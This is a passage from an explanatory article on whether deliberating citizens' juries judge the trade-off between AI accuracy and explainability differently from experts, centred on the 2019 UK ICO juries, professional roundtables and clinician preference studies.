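# Do deliberating publics judge AI decision-making differently from experts?

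## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison needs

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to make, or effectively make, decisions about people, such as which applicants get an interview or which patient receives a donated kidney. Specialists build these systems and write most of the guidance on how to use them. Since the late 2010s, regulators and researchers have also been asking groups of ordinary people, after days of evidence and discussion, how such automated decisions should work. Their answers sometimes look different from those of specialists, but it is hard to establish whether they really are, because hardly anyone has put the same question to both groups under the same conditions.

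In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a health research centre in Manchester presented several scenarios to two groups of 18 members of the public. In one, a police force could use an AI system to decide whether to prosecute someone for a minor offence or offer a rehabilitation programme instead. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), the police could choose from three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation, System B was right 85% of the time and gave a partial one, and System C was right 95% of the time and gave none.

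Accuracy here means the share of decisions that are correct by some stated standard. Explainability means how far someone can trace the reasons for a decision and tell them to the person concerned. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied both groups in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. They took a full explanation to be one that lets people follow the system's reasoning from start to end, and a partial explanation to be one that tells people which variables mattered but not how. Choosing between the systems involves a trade-off because gaining accuracy means losing some explainability, and vice versa.

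Participants also discussed two other benefits, speed and human contact, which the headline figures for the systems did not cover. Many had not realised how long people wait for a case to reach court. Some liked System A because they expected more interaction with police officers, who could take remorse into account. Votes for the most explainable system may therefore have partly been votes for human contact, and the tally alone does not separate the two.

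European data protection law protects some of these goods more strongly than others. The ICO summarised Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that makes such decisions must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The right to have a particular decision explained afterwards appears only in a recital, which, as van der Veer and colleagues point out, is not legally binding.

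### Mini-publics, juries and polls

The two groups of 18 were mini-publics. A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect a population, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a judgement. Organisers normally choose the members by lottery, or sortition, and balance the group to match the population on traits such as age and education. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which draws on 289 cases from 1986 to 2019, identifies a two-stage lottery as the most common method. Organisers typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to a random sample of the population, then draw the final group from the people who accept.

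Public authorities have used the citizens' jury more than any other kind of mini-public. The American political scientist Ned Crosby devised it in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics, and in 1974 he founded the Jefferson Center to develop it. Peter Dienel worked out a very similar design in Germany at about the same time, but Crosby learned of it only ten years later. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*, Crosby wanted a process that would strengthen reason and empathy among citizens discussing public policy. Gastil (2022) writes in *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022* that Crosby came to believe a randomly selected body of citizens would answer moral questions of policy, such as those about the Vietnam War, better than a skilled technocrat or a wise philosopher. This belief about who ought to decide does not imply that citizens and experts will decide differently,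 which is an empirical question.

A citizens' jury has roughly 12 to 30 members, who hear witnesses over several days and then reach conclusions or vote. Crosby's format has 12 to 24 people meeting for three to six consecutive days. Canadian and Australian versions tend to involve 36 to 45 people and run over several weekends, according to the OECD.

The organisers of the 2019 UK juries advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 18 people for Manchester and 18 for Coventry from these volunteers, rather than by postal lottery. They matched the jurors to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to a national survey of 2,074 adults on comfort with full automation. Telephone interviews screened out anyone with special knowledge or a stake in the subject. Each juror received £500 for the five days. A three-person oversight panel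 checked all the materials beforehand for bias towards either accuracy or explanation.

On the first two days the jurors heard four witnesses: one on the trade-off, one on the law, and two whom the organisers had asked to argue opposite sides. On the third and fourth days they considered four cases, including the police case. For each case, they read the scenario, watched a recorded interview with someone whose work was relevant to it, and questioned a computer scientist about how the systems would operate. They then listed advantages and drawbacks in small groups and voted anonymously and electronically, each giving up to three reasons. The verdict on each case was therefore a count of 36 private votes, and the jurors did not have to agree on a ruling. The last day was for general questions about automated decisions.

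A deliberative poll is larger and shorter. Organisers survey a random sample, invite the respondents to an event, and repeat the survey with the participants at the end. Between the surveys, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), small groups draw up questions and panels of experts answer them in plenary sessions, typically with an advisory board in charge of the briefing materials. The polls in the OECD's collection average 226 people and 1.6 days. Organisers treat the measured change in opinion as the change the whole public would undergo if it were well informed. That inference is much safer with a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, since opinions can drift between surveys for unrelated reasons.

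For a comparison with experts, the poll has an advantage over the jury because it records what people thought before they deliberated. The UK organisers did question applicants beforehand, but they asked about comfort with full automation, which is not what the jurors later voted on.

### Which experts

Here, an expert is someone with specialist knowledge of AI or of the field where people use it. Experts in this sense can know very different things. An AI developer knows how the system produces its output, a clinician knows what a wrong diagnosis does to a patient, a data protection lawyer knows what the organisation must disclose, and an ethicist may know none of these things in detail. A person can also be an expert in the field but a novice in AI, such as a job counsellor with twenty years' experience who knows nothing about machine learning.

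Experts also disagree with one another. A month after the juries, the ICO held three roundtables, one for data scientists and researchers, one for senior executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Some participants thought explanations of AI decisions should largely resemble the ones human decision-makers give. Others wanted a higher standard for AI because, they argued, people tend to give socially convenient explanations that do not reflect how they really decided. Some specialists also dispute the premise of the jury question. They hold that a highly accurate system can also be explainable, with more effort, and that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is artificial.

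Experts may have a stake as well as knowledge. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that physicians want explainable systems partly because they are often accountable for the decision and must justify it to patients. Patients already rely on someone else's judgement. If physicians and patients disagree about explanation, their different roles might account for it just as well as the physicians' greater knowledge. Saying that experts think otherwise is therefore nearly meaningless without specifying which experts, and a gap between a jury and one profession should be compared with the gaps between professions.

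### Four cells, and a comparison that mixes them

The groups in these studies can differ in whether their members are experts and whether they have deliberated. That makes four possible types of group, and most kinds of study include only one or two.

| | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Opinion surveys; the first survey in a deliberative poll | Citizens' juries; the final survey in a deliberative poll |
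| **Experts** | Surveys of specialists | Panels of specialists who hear evidence and discuss it |

In the survey *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts and members of the public rated the same 71 brief scenarios. The survey fills both cells on the left and allows a clean comparison of the two groups' first reactions. A citizens' jury fills only the top right cell, which is for members of the public who have deliberated. Examples are the UK juries and the Brussels jury in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), whose members considered an AI system for sharing out electricity during brownouts. Very little work on automated decisions belongs in the bottom right cell, which is for experts who have deliberated.

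Comparing a deliberating public with experts who have not deliberated makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of deliberation. Van der Veer and colleagues compared their jurors, most of whom preferred accuracy to explanation in the healthcare cases, with physicians in an earlier survey by Diprose and colleagues, where 88% of 170 preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. The jurors had spent days on the subject, while the physicians had answered a questionnaire. Nobody told the physicians that explanation would reduce accuracy, which van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge may also account for part of the gap. The evidence supports little more than their cautious conclusion that citizens may value explainability in healthcare less than professionals often assume.

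A little algebra shows how the diagonal misleads, even when the question is identical. Let $P$ be the share of the public that picks the most accurate system and $E$ the share of experts, with a subscript 0 before deliberation and 1 after it. Then

$$P_1 - E_0 = (P_0 - E_0) + (P_1 - P_0).$$

Comparing a jury of the public that has deliberated with a survey of experts who have not combines the initial difference between the two groups with the effect of deliberation on the public. Suppose half of each group initially prefers the accurate system, and discussion raises both to 80%. The public and experts agree before and after discussion, but comparing the jury with the expert survey shows a gap of 30 percentage points. The same comparison can also hide a difference. If discussion moves experts from 80% to 95% and the public from 50% to 80%, the comparison shows no gap, although the groups differ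 by 30 percentage points before discussion and 15 after.

We can find out whether deliberation changes experts' views only by having some experts deliberate. On a narrow technical matter, it seems plausible that experts have already deliberated during their careers, so that $E_0$ and $E_1$ are much the same. This is less plausible for a choice between accuracy, explanation, speed and contact, where a data scientist may never have heard a defendant's or a patient's side and a clinician may never have thought about data protection law. Being qualified also doesn't guarantee that an expert will give a considered judgement in a survey. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* warns that short imaginary scenarios capture quick emotional evaluations from experts and public alike.

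### The paired comparison

In a paired comparison, a public group and an expert group get the same question, materials and time to deliberate, which fills both cells on the right. If the organisers also survey everyone at the start, they fill all four cells and can test whether deliberation moves the two groups by different amounts by calculating $(P_1 - P_0) - (E_1 - E_0)$. The groups need to meet separately, because otherwise the experts may persuade or silence the public participants. Ideally there are several groups on each side, since one forceful speaker can sway a single panel.

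A health policy study offers a model for a fair comparison. In *Disinvestment policy and the public funding of assisted reproductive technologies*, Hodgetts, Hiller and colleagues (2014) asked whether Australia should change the criteria for subsidising fertility treatment such as IVF. They held separate forums in Adelaide for 14 randomly sampled citizens, eight clinicians and nine former patients, so that people could speak without worrying about who in the room knew more. All three groups heard the same evidence: a systematic review showing that treatment works less well with age, particularly after 42, along with cost figures, an ethical analysis and the policies of other countries.

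All the groups worried about equity and patients' responsibility, and all broadly preferred limits based on individual factors to limits based on a woman's age or number of treatment cycles. But the citizens were open to making subsidy depend on weight and smoking, whereas clinicians and patients wanted help with these to be part of the treatment. Because the groups considered the same question and evidence, this difference is hard to explain by one side having been better informed.

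The study still had only one small forum of each kind, and either the researchers picked the clinicians for their experience or medical bodies nominated them. Each group met twice, and before the second round Hodgetts and colleagues told everyone what the other groups had concluded. That is sensible for making policy, but it meant the groups could influence one another's judgements after the first round.

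A limited literature search in December 2026 found no full paired comparison on automated decisions. The ICO's roundtables do not qualify because the professionals reacted to the jurors' findings instead of working through the jurors' question themselves. Other studies each fall short on one point. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops for healthcare and computing professionals and four for laypeople, but they were about health chatbots, not decisions about a person. *Professional expectations and patient expectations concerning the development of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI that diagnoses a lung condition, used a workshop for professionals and a focus group for patients and carers, so the groups differed in format as well as expertise. In *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental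 Health Inpatient Settings*, patients, clinicians and vendors shared one online workshop, so there is no way to know what each group would have concluded separately.

The closest study to such a comparison is the Austrian *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), which ran eight focus groups on an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company had built the algorithm for the Austrian employment agency, which never put it into live use. Four groups consisted mainly of job counsellors, trainers and their colleagues, two of job-seekers, and two of members of the general public. Every group read the same mock newspaper article and could consult the same 36 printed question-and-answer sheets. Each group had 40 minutes with the sheets, using the last ten to decide jointly whether to deploy the system, and every participant cast a secret yes-or-no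 ballot before and after. The study therefore roughly fills all four cells, experts and the public before and after deliberation, but for only one kind of expert.

The study by Schmude and colleagues falls short of the standard in its scale and its choice of participants. The groups had three to five members and met for about 90 minutes. The researchers recruited through organisations and their own contacts rather than by lottery. They admitted only people with no technical knowledge of machine learning, so the experts were employment specialists and the study provides no evidence about AI developers. Schmude and colleagues say that their numbers describe only these participants.

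Their observations expose a weakness in the standard, though. Two of the employment groups, whose members knew and trusted one another, divided up the sheets and explained them to each other. The job-seekers often gave up, and one said she was too stupid for the task. Although the groups had the same sheets and the same amount of time, they did not have an equal chance to deliberate. For a fair comparison, researchers therefore also need to check that both sides could use what they received, for instance with factual questions like the four that Schmude and colleagues set, before interpreting a difference in votes as a difference in values.

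## Two UK juries on accuracy and explanation, and the professionals who responded

The two UK juries of 2019 left an unusually detailed record of how members of the public choose between accuracy and explanation after hearing days of evidence. The first met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the second in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March, according to the Jefferson Center, which supplied the facilitators. Professionals discussed the verdicts in March but did not vote on the jurors' cases, so the juries provide evidence only about a deliberating public. Any comparison with experts has to draw on other studies, nearly all of which examined clinicians who had not deliberated.

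The police case was one of four. In the others, the National Health Service (NHS) could use AI to diagnose strokes or to match donated kidneys with patients, and a private company could use it to shortlist job applicants. The choice between Systems A, B and C was the same in all four cases.

Van der Veer and colleagues describe System A as an expert system, which follows rules that people have written. System B was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and System C used deep learning, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. By design, A was less accurate than a human expert, B was about as accurate and C was more accurate. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted each way, with percentages for the choice of system.

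| | Stroke | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How important is it for an individual to receive an explanation?** | | | | |
| Very important | 4 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| Fairly important | 6 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Not very important | 21 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| Not at all important | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Don't know | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **How much does it matter that System C would give almost no explanation?** | | | | |
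| Very much | 4 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Quite a lot | 5 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Not very much | 24 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Not at all | 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Which system should the organisation choose?** | | | | |
| System A (75%, full explanation) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| System B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| System C (95%, no explanation) | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

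In healthcare, 86% of jurors chose System C for strokes and 92% for kidneys. In recruitment, 56% chose System B, most of them from Coventry. The police case produced no majority. System A came first with 42%, but 21 of the 36 jurors chose a more accurate system, and 28 chose one that gave at least a partial explanation. If those who chose A or C had B as their second choice, B would have won head-to-head votes against A by 21 to 15 and against C by 28 to 8. Most jurors therefore wanted some explanation in criminal justice but disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for it, so saying they wanted full explanations is a bit too strong.

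Before selection, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with more decisions becoming fully automated as systems improve. According to HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, the project page of a Manchester health research centre, jurors at first worried about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over. Nobody asked them to choose between the three systems on the first morning, so the votes for System C do not show that they changed their minds.

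### What the choice costs in errors

In 1,000 decisions, System A makes 250 errors, System B 150 and System C 50. A juror who chooses A over C accepts 200 more errors so that all 1,000 people get a full explanation, which is one extra error for every five explanations. Choosing B over C adds 100 errors and provides partial explanations, and choosing A over B adds another 100 and provides full ones.

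Let $h$ be the harm done by one wrong decision, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be what a full and a partial explanation are worth to the person who gets one, all in the same units. Then A is better than C if

$$1000\,v_A > 200\,h, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad v_A > \frac{h}{5}.$$

By the same reasoning, B is better than C if $v_B > h/10$, and A is better than B if $v_A - v_B > h/10$.

The jurors' votes fit this sum fairly well, even if none of them thought in these terms. A wrong stroke diagnosis can kill, and most jurors thought the patient had little use for an explanation, so $h$ is large and $v$ is small. In recruitment, jurors put little weight on accuracy because they did not think there was necessarily one best person for the job, while a rejected applicant could learn from feedback. In the police case both quantities are large, which may be why the jurors split three ways. A wrong decision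 can shape someone's future or leave the public exposed to a person who reoffends, and an explanation can help with rehabilitation.

The sum leaves out that an explanation may be worth most to the people whom the system got wrong, because it helps them contest the decision. Suppose people use System A's explanations to reverse a share $r$ of its errors, while nobody reverses any of System C's errors and nobody overturns a correct decision. System A is then left with $250(1-r)$ errors, which falls to System C's 50 only when $r = 0.8$. People would have to reverse four out of five of System A's errors to make it as accurate as System C in practice, and two out of three of System B's.

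Those are demanding rates. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with various kinds of AI help. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did not meaningfully improve the physicians' accuracy, and explanations may even have persuaded people to trust wrong advice. A defendant who knows the facts of their own case might be better at spotting errors than a physician looking at a photograph. Still, a juror who votes for System A probably needs to think that explanations are useful for more than catching errors.

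### The jurors' reasons

Many jurors did think so. The reason that best separates the healthcare cases from the others is whether the person can act on an explanation. Job applicants could use one to improve their next application, and offenders could use one to see what they had to change. The ICO reports that some jurors thought an explanation would be of limited use in the healthcare cases because the factors behind the decision could not change. They felt that the match itself mattered more to a kidney patient than the reasons for it. A juror in Coventry compared this to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

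A minority of jurors chose System B even in the healthcare cases. They thought that some explanation could help patients avoid a second stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. Others made the same argument about job applicants, so the disagreement was partly factual, about how much a patient can do with the information.

Jurors also asked whether the system could be biased. Nobody raised bias in the stroke case. In the kidney case, some noticed that the data included only people well enough to receive a transplant, so there is little evidence about sicker patients who might also benefit. Jurors discussed bias at more length in recruitment and criminal justice, where they thought the data were more subjective. They expected an explainable system to make bias easier to find and correct. Some, however, hoped that System C would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

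A Coventry juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in the police case because the data were subjective anyway. This objection is stronger than it may look, because calling a system 95% accurate requires knowing what the right decisions were. A later scan can confirm a stroke, but no comparable test can show whether someone deserved prosecution. If the standard for a right decision is biased, so is the count of System A's 200 extra errors, and the case for System C is weaker than that count suggests.

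Jurors also considered whether people currently explain such decisions. When the organisers asked on the last day, only one of the 36 jurors thought that AI decisions should come with explanations where a human would not normally give one. Where humans do usually explain themselves, most jurors wanted AI to give similar explanations. None concluded that every automated decision needs an explanation. One juror justified a vote in the stroke case by writing that, according to the evidence, most stroke patients don't ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. The jurors' expectations thus depended heavily on current practice, which isn't necessarily good practice. If hospitals began to explain diagnoses routinely, jurors applying the same rule would demand explanations from AI.

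Finally, jurors cared who would deliver the decision. They could accept an unexplained kidney match partly because they expected a doctor to pass on the news and answer questions. Several liked that System C would leave the doctor's sympathetic role intact. In the police case, they saw the explanation as the start of a conversation between the officer and the offender. Oddly, jurors asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision only in the healthcare cases, where they went on to choose the system whose decisions would be hardest to investigate.

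Some jurors also mentioned money, pointing out that an organisation that gave no explanations would save time and staff. A few accepted this as a reason for the private company in the recruitment case too. Others feared that doctors would rely too much on a system that was almost always right, and lose their skills.

It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. Van der Veer and colleagues sorted the jurors' comments, notes from the discussions and written lists of advantages into themes, and did not count how many votes each theme accounted for. The cases also differ in too many ways at once. The ICO listed seven features that might explain the pattern:

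- how urgent the decision is
- how serious its effects are
- whether the person can change the factors behind it
- how much room there is for bias
- how much room there is for interpretation
- whether the data come from a scientific or a social process
- how much the recipient of the explanation knows

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features, especially when the two healthcare cases are alike on most of them and also had a different kind of witness. "Healthcare" may be only a convenient label for cases in which errors are grave and explanations are of little use to the patient. Some healthcare decisions don't fit that description. For example, a system that denied someone a place on a weight-loss programme would have more in common with the recruitment case.

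### What the professionals made of the verdicts

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, took the results to professionals at three roundtables in London, on consecutive days in March 2019. The ICO's breakdown by sector adds up to 57 participants, 43 from private organisations, nine from public bodies and five from charities and similar organisations.

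The roundtables can be compared only loosely with the juries. A chair led each group through three topics: how participants' own organisations handled AI decisions, the juries' findings and the planned guidance. Nobody voted, and the ICO's note-takers recorded views without counting them, so the notes show which opinions came up but not how common they were. Because the participants build, buy or check AI systems for organisations, their views are also no guide to what doctors or police officers would have said.

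The professionals agreed with the jurors on the main point, that the need for an explanation depends on context. All three groups also recognised that explanations help people challenge decisions and change their behaviour. The professionals generally regarded the jurors' demands as modest and achievable, particularly in healthcare.

Executives at the second roundtable went further, suggesting that some organisations claim explainable AI is technically infeasible when the real obstacle is cost. If they are right, organisations must often choose between explanation and money, and only sometimes between explanation and accuracy. The jurors' votes do not settle how much a company should spend on explaining a highly accurate system, because the jurors considered systems with fixed combinations of accuracy and explanation. Their remarks about saving staff time suggest they would have given cost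 some weight.

The professionals also raised points that the jurors had barely discussed. They thought that the importance of an explanation depends on who receives it, and that a healthcare professional might need one more than the patient does. Some proposed a hierarchy of explanations, so that people could choose the level of detail that suited them. The data scientists insisted that an explanation should truthfully justify the decision, because an organisation could easily placate people with an account that misrepresents the system.

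Most of their warnings concerned explanations that reveal too much. People who learn exactly how a system scores them may game it. A detailed explanation can give away commercial secrets or include personal data about someone else. It may also increase distrust by showing how complicated the process is. Jurors had worried about detail too, but because the recipient might not understand the explanation or might be in no state to take it in.

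This difference in emphasis probably reflects the two groups' positions, since gaming and trade secrets are problems for whoever operates the system. But the ICO had not asked the jurors what an explanation should contain or when people should get it, so their silence on these points isn't evidence that they would have dismissed them.

The contrast is a little clearer on bias. The jurors wanted explanations as a check on bias in some cases but not in the stroke case, while the professionals thought this check was important in every case. The professionals may have known more, since medical data can be biased in ways that would not occur to someone who had spent a few hours on a stroke scenario.

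The professionals disagreed about whether AI explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones. Those who said no suspected that people were making an unwarranted exception of AI by demanding details they would never ask of a human decision-maker. On a narrower question, all but one of the jurors agreed with this group that AI decisions do not need explaining where human decisions do not. The largest visible disagreement on this point was therefore among the professionals.

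The professionals were also divided over public education, which the jurors had strongly favoured. When the ICO asked the jurors what else would build confidence in AI decisions, 40% of their suggestions, and six of the ten they ranked highest, concerned education or awareness. Some executives liked the idea as a way to correct misconceptions. Some participants at the roundtable for lawyers and data protection officers thought more information might only confuse people. A participant in the data scientists' group pointed out that people who know their rights use them more, which some organisations might not want.

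### Do citizens value explanation less than professionals assume?

Van der Veer and colleagues suggested that the public and professionals might judge AI decision-making differently. For professionals' views, they relied largely on the survey by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% of physicians preferred explainable AI. Explainability was also associated with better understanding of the AI and more trust in it.

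Choosing an explanation in that survey meant giving up nothing, so a physician who valued it at all would choose it. In the notation above, the survey tested whether $v > 0$, while the jurors' choice between Systems A and C tested whether $v_A > h/5$. The same person can easily meet the first condition but not the second.

Some of the jurors did that. In the kidney case, 13 of them said it was very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation, yet 33 of the 36 chose System C, which gave none, so at least ten did both. In the stroke case, at least five of the ten who called an explanation important also chose System C. If the organisers had asked only whether explanations were important, they would have reported that over a third of the public considers them important in kidney matching, and would not have learned that only three jurors voted against System C. A physician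 survey that asks only that question could mislead in the same way.

The survey by Diprose and colleagues also measured what physicians prefer for themselves, not what they assume their patients want. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) later interviewed clinicians about patients' preferences for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*. The clinicians were unsure whether patients would prefer explainable AI, but broadly agreed that patients want accurate systems that their clinicians can trust, and want a clinician to be responsible for the outcome. The jurors said something similar about kidney matching. The professionals at the ICO's roundtables found the jurors' demands modest, so they may have expected the public to demand more, but this is thin evidence for a widespread false assumption.

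Like the survey by Diprose and colleagues, two other surveys of health professionals do not show how much accuracy participants would give up for explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports that more than 87% of participants considered it important to know how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) also rated explanations as important, both before and after seeing examples.

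#### Clinicians who had to weigh accuracy

Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues came closer to the jurors' question. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they interviewed 23 UK clinicians about AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to detect heart attacks. The clinicians worked in emergency medicine, cardiology, anaesthesia, critical care and general practice, and two were junior doctors early in their training. The interviewers defined explainability as humans' ability to fully understand every step an algorithm takes to reach its output, much like the full explanation the jurors considered.

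Most of the clinicians said they did not particularly need to understand how the algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was guaranteed to be highly accurate. They said there is no time in an emergency to reason about a computer's output. Some added that existing ECG software gives no reasons, and that an experienced doctor's reading relies on instinct that is just as hard to explain. A few wanted explanations so that they would know the algorithm's weaknesses or could reassure patients that they understood the machine.

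This goes against the picture of physicians who insist on explanation, but the finding depends heavily on the guarantee of accuracy. The same clinicians distrusted the ECG software they already had, and one called it "wildly inaccurate". Doctors who are unsure of a system's accuracy have good reason to want an explanation, because it gives them a way to check, and a guarantee removes that reason. The jurors also had to take the 95% figure as given. The interviews were short, with a median of 21 minutes, and the researchers recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth. They did not offer the clinicians a less accurate system with a better explanation, so the clinicians did not face quite the same trade-off as the jurors.

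Discrete choice experiments do pose trade-offs. Researchers show respondents pairs or small sets of imaginary products that differ in several attributes, such as accuracy, price and speed, and ask them to choose. After enough choices, a statistical model can estimate the value $\beta$ that respondents place on each level of each attribute. The relative importance of attribute $k$ is then

$$RI_k = \frac{\max \beta_k - \min \beta_k}{\sum_j (\max \beta_j - \min \beta_j)},$$

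which is the difference in value between its best and worst levels, as a share of those differences for all the attributes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 such experiments. They counted each combination of a disease and a use of AI as a separate context, which gave 30 contexts. Effectiveness (mainly accuracy) was the most important attribute in 17 of them. Seven of the 27 studies surveyed health professionals, but only three of those included explainability. These three surveyed 91 US primary care providers and 66 US radiologists, both choosing AI for breast cancer screening or diagnosis, and 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals. All three groups ranked effectiveness first.

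These studies are probably the best available answers to the question that Diprose and colleagues left open. When the clinicians in them had to give up one attribute for another, they behaved more like the jurors in the healthcare cases than like the 88%. Other respondents showed a similar pattern. Explainability came first in only one context in the review, a South African survey of the public that did not include effectiveness among its attributes.

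The ranking depends on the levels researchers choose for each attribute, as Zhang and colleagues warn. In one Chinese study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while time to diagnosis ranged only from zero to 30 minutes, which makes accuracy look more important than it might otherwise. One exception to the ranking is a study of 362 clinicians in Ghana, in which interaction with the system ranked first and effectiveness last, although explainability was not an option.

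In a study by von Wedel and Hagist (2022), *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, 114 German radiologists cared more about saving time than about detecting more anomalies, but every tool they were offered was at least as good as a radiologist. Von Wedel and Hagist had originally included worse tools, but removed them because the radiologists who helped to design the study avoided any such tool whatever its other merits. The result therefore concerns improvements beyond the existing standard. It gives little evidence about whether radiologists would accept more errors to save time, so the study is not clearly another exception.

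The Australian professionals faced that choice more directly. Zhang and colleagues report that they valued keeping accuracy at its current level, rather than letting it fall, at 111 minutes of time. Clinicians may treat current accuracy as a minimum and look for other benefits once it is met. The jurors, by contrast, gave up explanation to get better than human-level accuracy. This difference, if real, would be more interesting than the gap van der Veer and colleagues proposed, but the studies differ in so many respects that it is only a guess.

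Clinicians do not all agree. *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (2025) reports interviews with precision oncology experts, who mostly wanted explainable algorithms, especially for cases where the algorithm and the physician disagree. Two called explainability overrated and thought it could not be achieved without losing performance.

#### Patients and the wider public

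The evidence is no stronger for the other half of the claim, that citizens value explanation relatively little in healthcare. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) compares the juries with a German choice survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues. The patients gave explainability 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was larger among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% to 16.0%. And 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

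Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 members of the Danish public for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Respondents cared most about having a physician responsible for the decision, and second most about explainability, provided that the AI performed no worse than a physician. That proviso may explain much of the contrast with the juries, whose explainable System A performed worse than a human expert. The respondents in these surveys did not deliberate, so the difference could also come from what the jurors learned in five days.

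In a more direct comparison, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023) carried out 40 interviews with physicians and patients about a tool that predicts survival after a heart pump is implanted. The two groups had similar criteria for trusting the tool, centred on accuracy and validity. As in the surveys, neither group deliberated before giving its views.

These studies suggest that much of the apparent gap between citizens and clinicians arises because they were asked different questions. Both groups like explanations that don't reduce accuracy, and in several studies both put accuracy first when they have to choose. There may still be a real difference, since physicians have to answer for decisions in a way that patients do not. But the contrast between the 88% figure for physicians and the 86% to 92% of jurors who chose System C is poor evidence of one.

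### From the verdicts to the UK guidance

The ICO had a practical use for the juries because the UK government had asked it and the Alan Turing Institute in April 2018 to write guidance on how to explain AI decisions. According to HERC, jurors and policymakers discussed the findings at a workshop in May 2019, after the roundtables. The ICO published its interim report the following month.

The ICO drew two main lessons for the guidance. Organisations should fit the explanation to the context, because no single approach suits every decision, and they needed a list of explanation types to choose from. The ICO reasoned that a person who does not want to follow a system's logic may still want to know, for instance, how its safety was tested. The three systems in the jury cases had offered only one type of explanation, an account of the system's reasoning, in varying amounts.

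The resulting guidance, the ICO's *Explaining AI in practice*, advises technical teams on how to select an explanation for their sector and use, and how to choose a model that is explainable enough for the purpose. For opaque models, it covers supplementary tools that extract some elements of how the model works. The jurors had no such option, because System C came without any explanation.

Van der Veer and colleagues wanted policymakers to take a similar approach. They argued that a right to an explanation in every case might go against citizens' preferences and interests, and they recommended separate rules for each domain instead. They also suggested that developers of healthcare systems could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results. Sometimes the simple model will be about as accurate, so nobody will have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

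It is hard to tell how much the juries changed the guidance. The professionals had also asked for flexible guidance that was not too prescriptive, so the ICO might well have chosen a context-based approach without consulting the public. The jurors' clearest contribution was to show that people who had thought about the matter for a week did not want an explanation of everything. The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, so an organisation cannot use the jurors' preference for System C to justify withholding information that data protection law requires it to give.

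## Juries with open questions: human contact, speed and oversight

The UK jurors of 2019 had to choose one of three ready-made systems. Speed and human contact seem to have influenced some of their votes, though neither was offered as an option. Organisers of other juries have set no options. They asked when, if ever, it is right to use AI for a particular purpose, and let the jurors write the conditions themselves.

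Jurors given open questions can ask for things the organisers had not thought of, such as having a doctor deliver bad news. The drawback is that they don't have to give anything up in return. A juror who chose System A over System C accepted more errors, but a juror who writes that a person must always check the result has not necessarily accepted a longer wait.

Four juries of this kind stand out. The RSA, a London charity, held one on automated decisions in recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. Researchers at the University of Wollongong held one on AI that detects disease. IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, held one in Ireland, and a university team studying energy held one in Brussels. None of the organisers convened a matching panel of experts, so the juries provide evidence only about a deliberating public. The closest we can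 get to a comparison is between the juries' conditions and guidance that experts wrote for other purposes.

| Jury | Question | People and time | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2018 | Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems? | 25 to 29 people; four days between May and October | Market research company |
| Australia, 2023 | Under which circumstances, if any, should health systems use AI to detect or diagnose disease? | 30 people; 15 days online and three in Sydney | Letters to 6,000 random households, then a balanced lottery |
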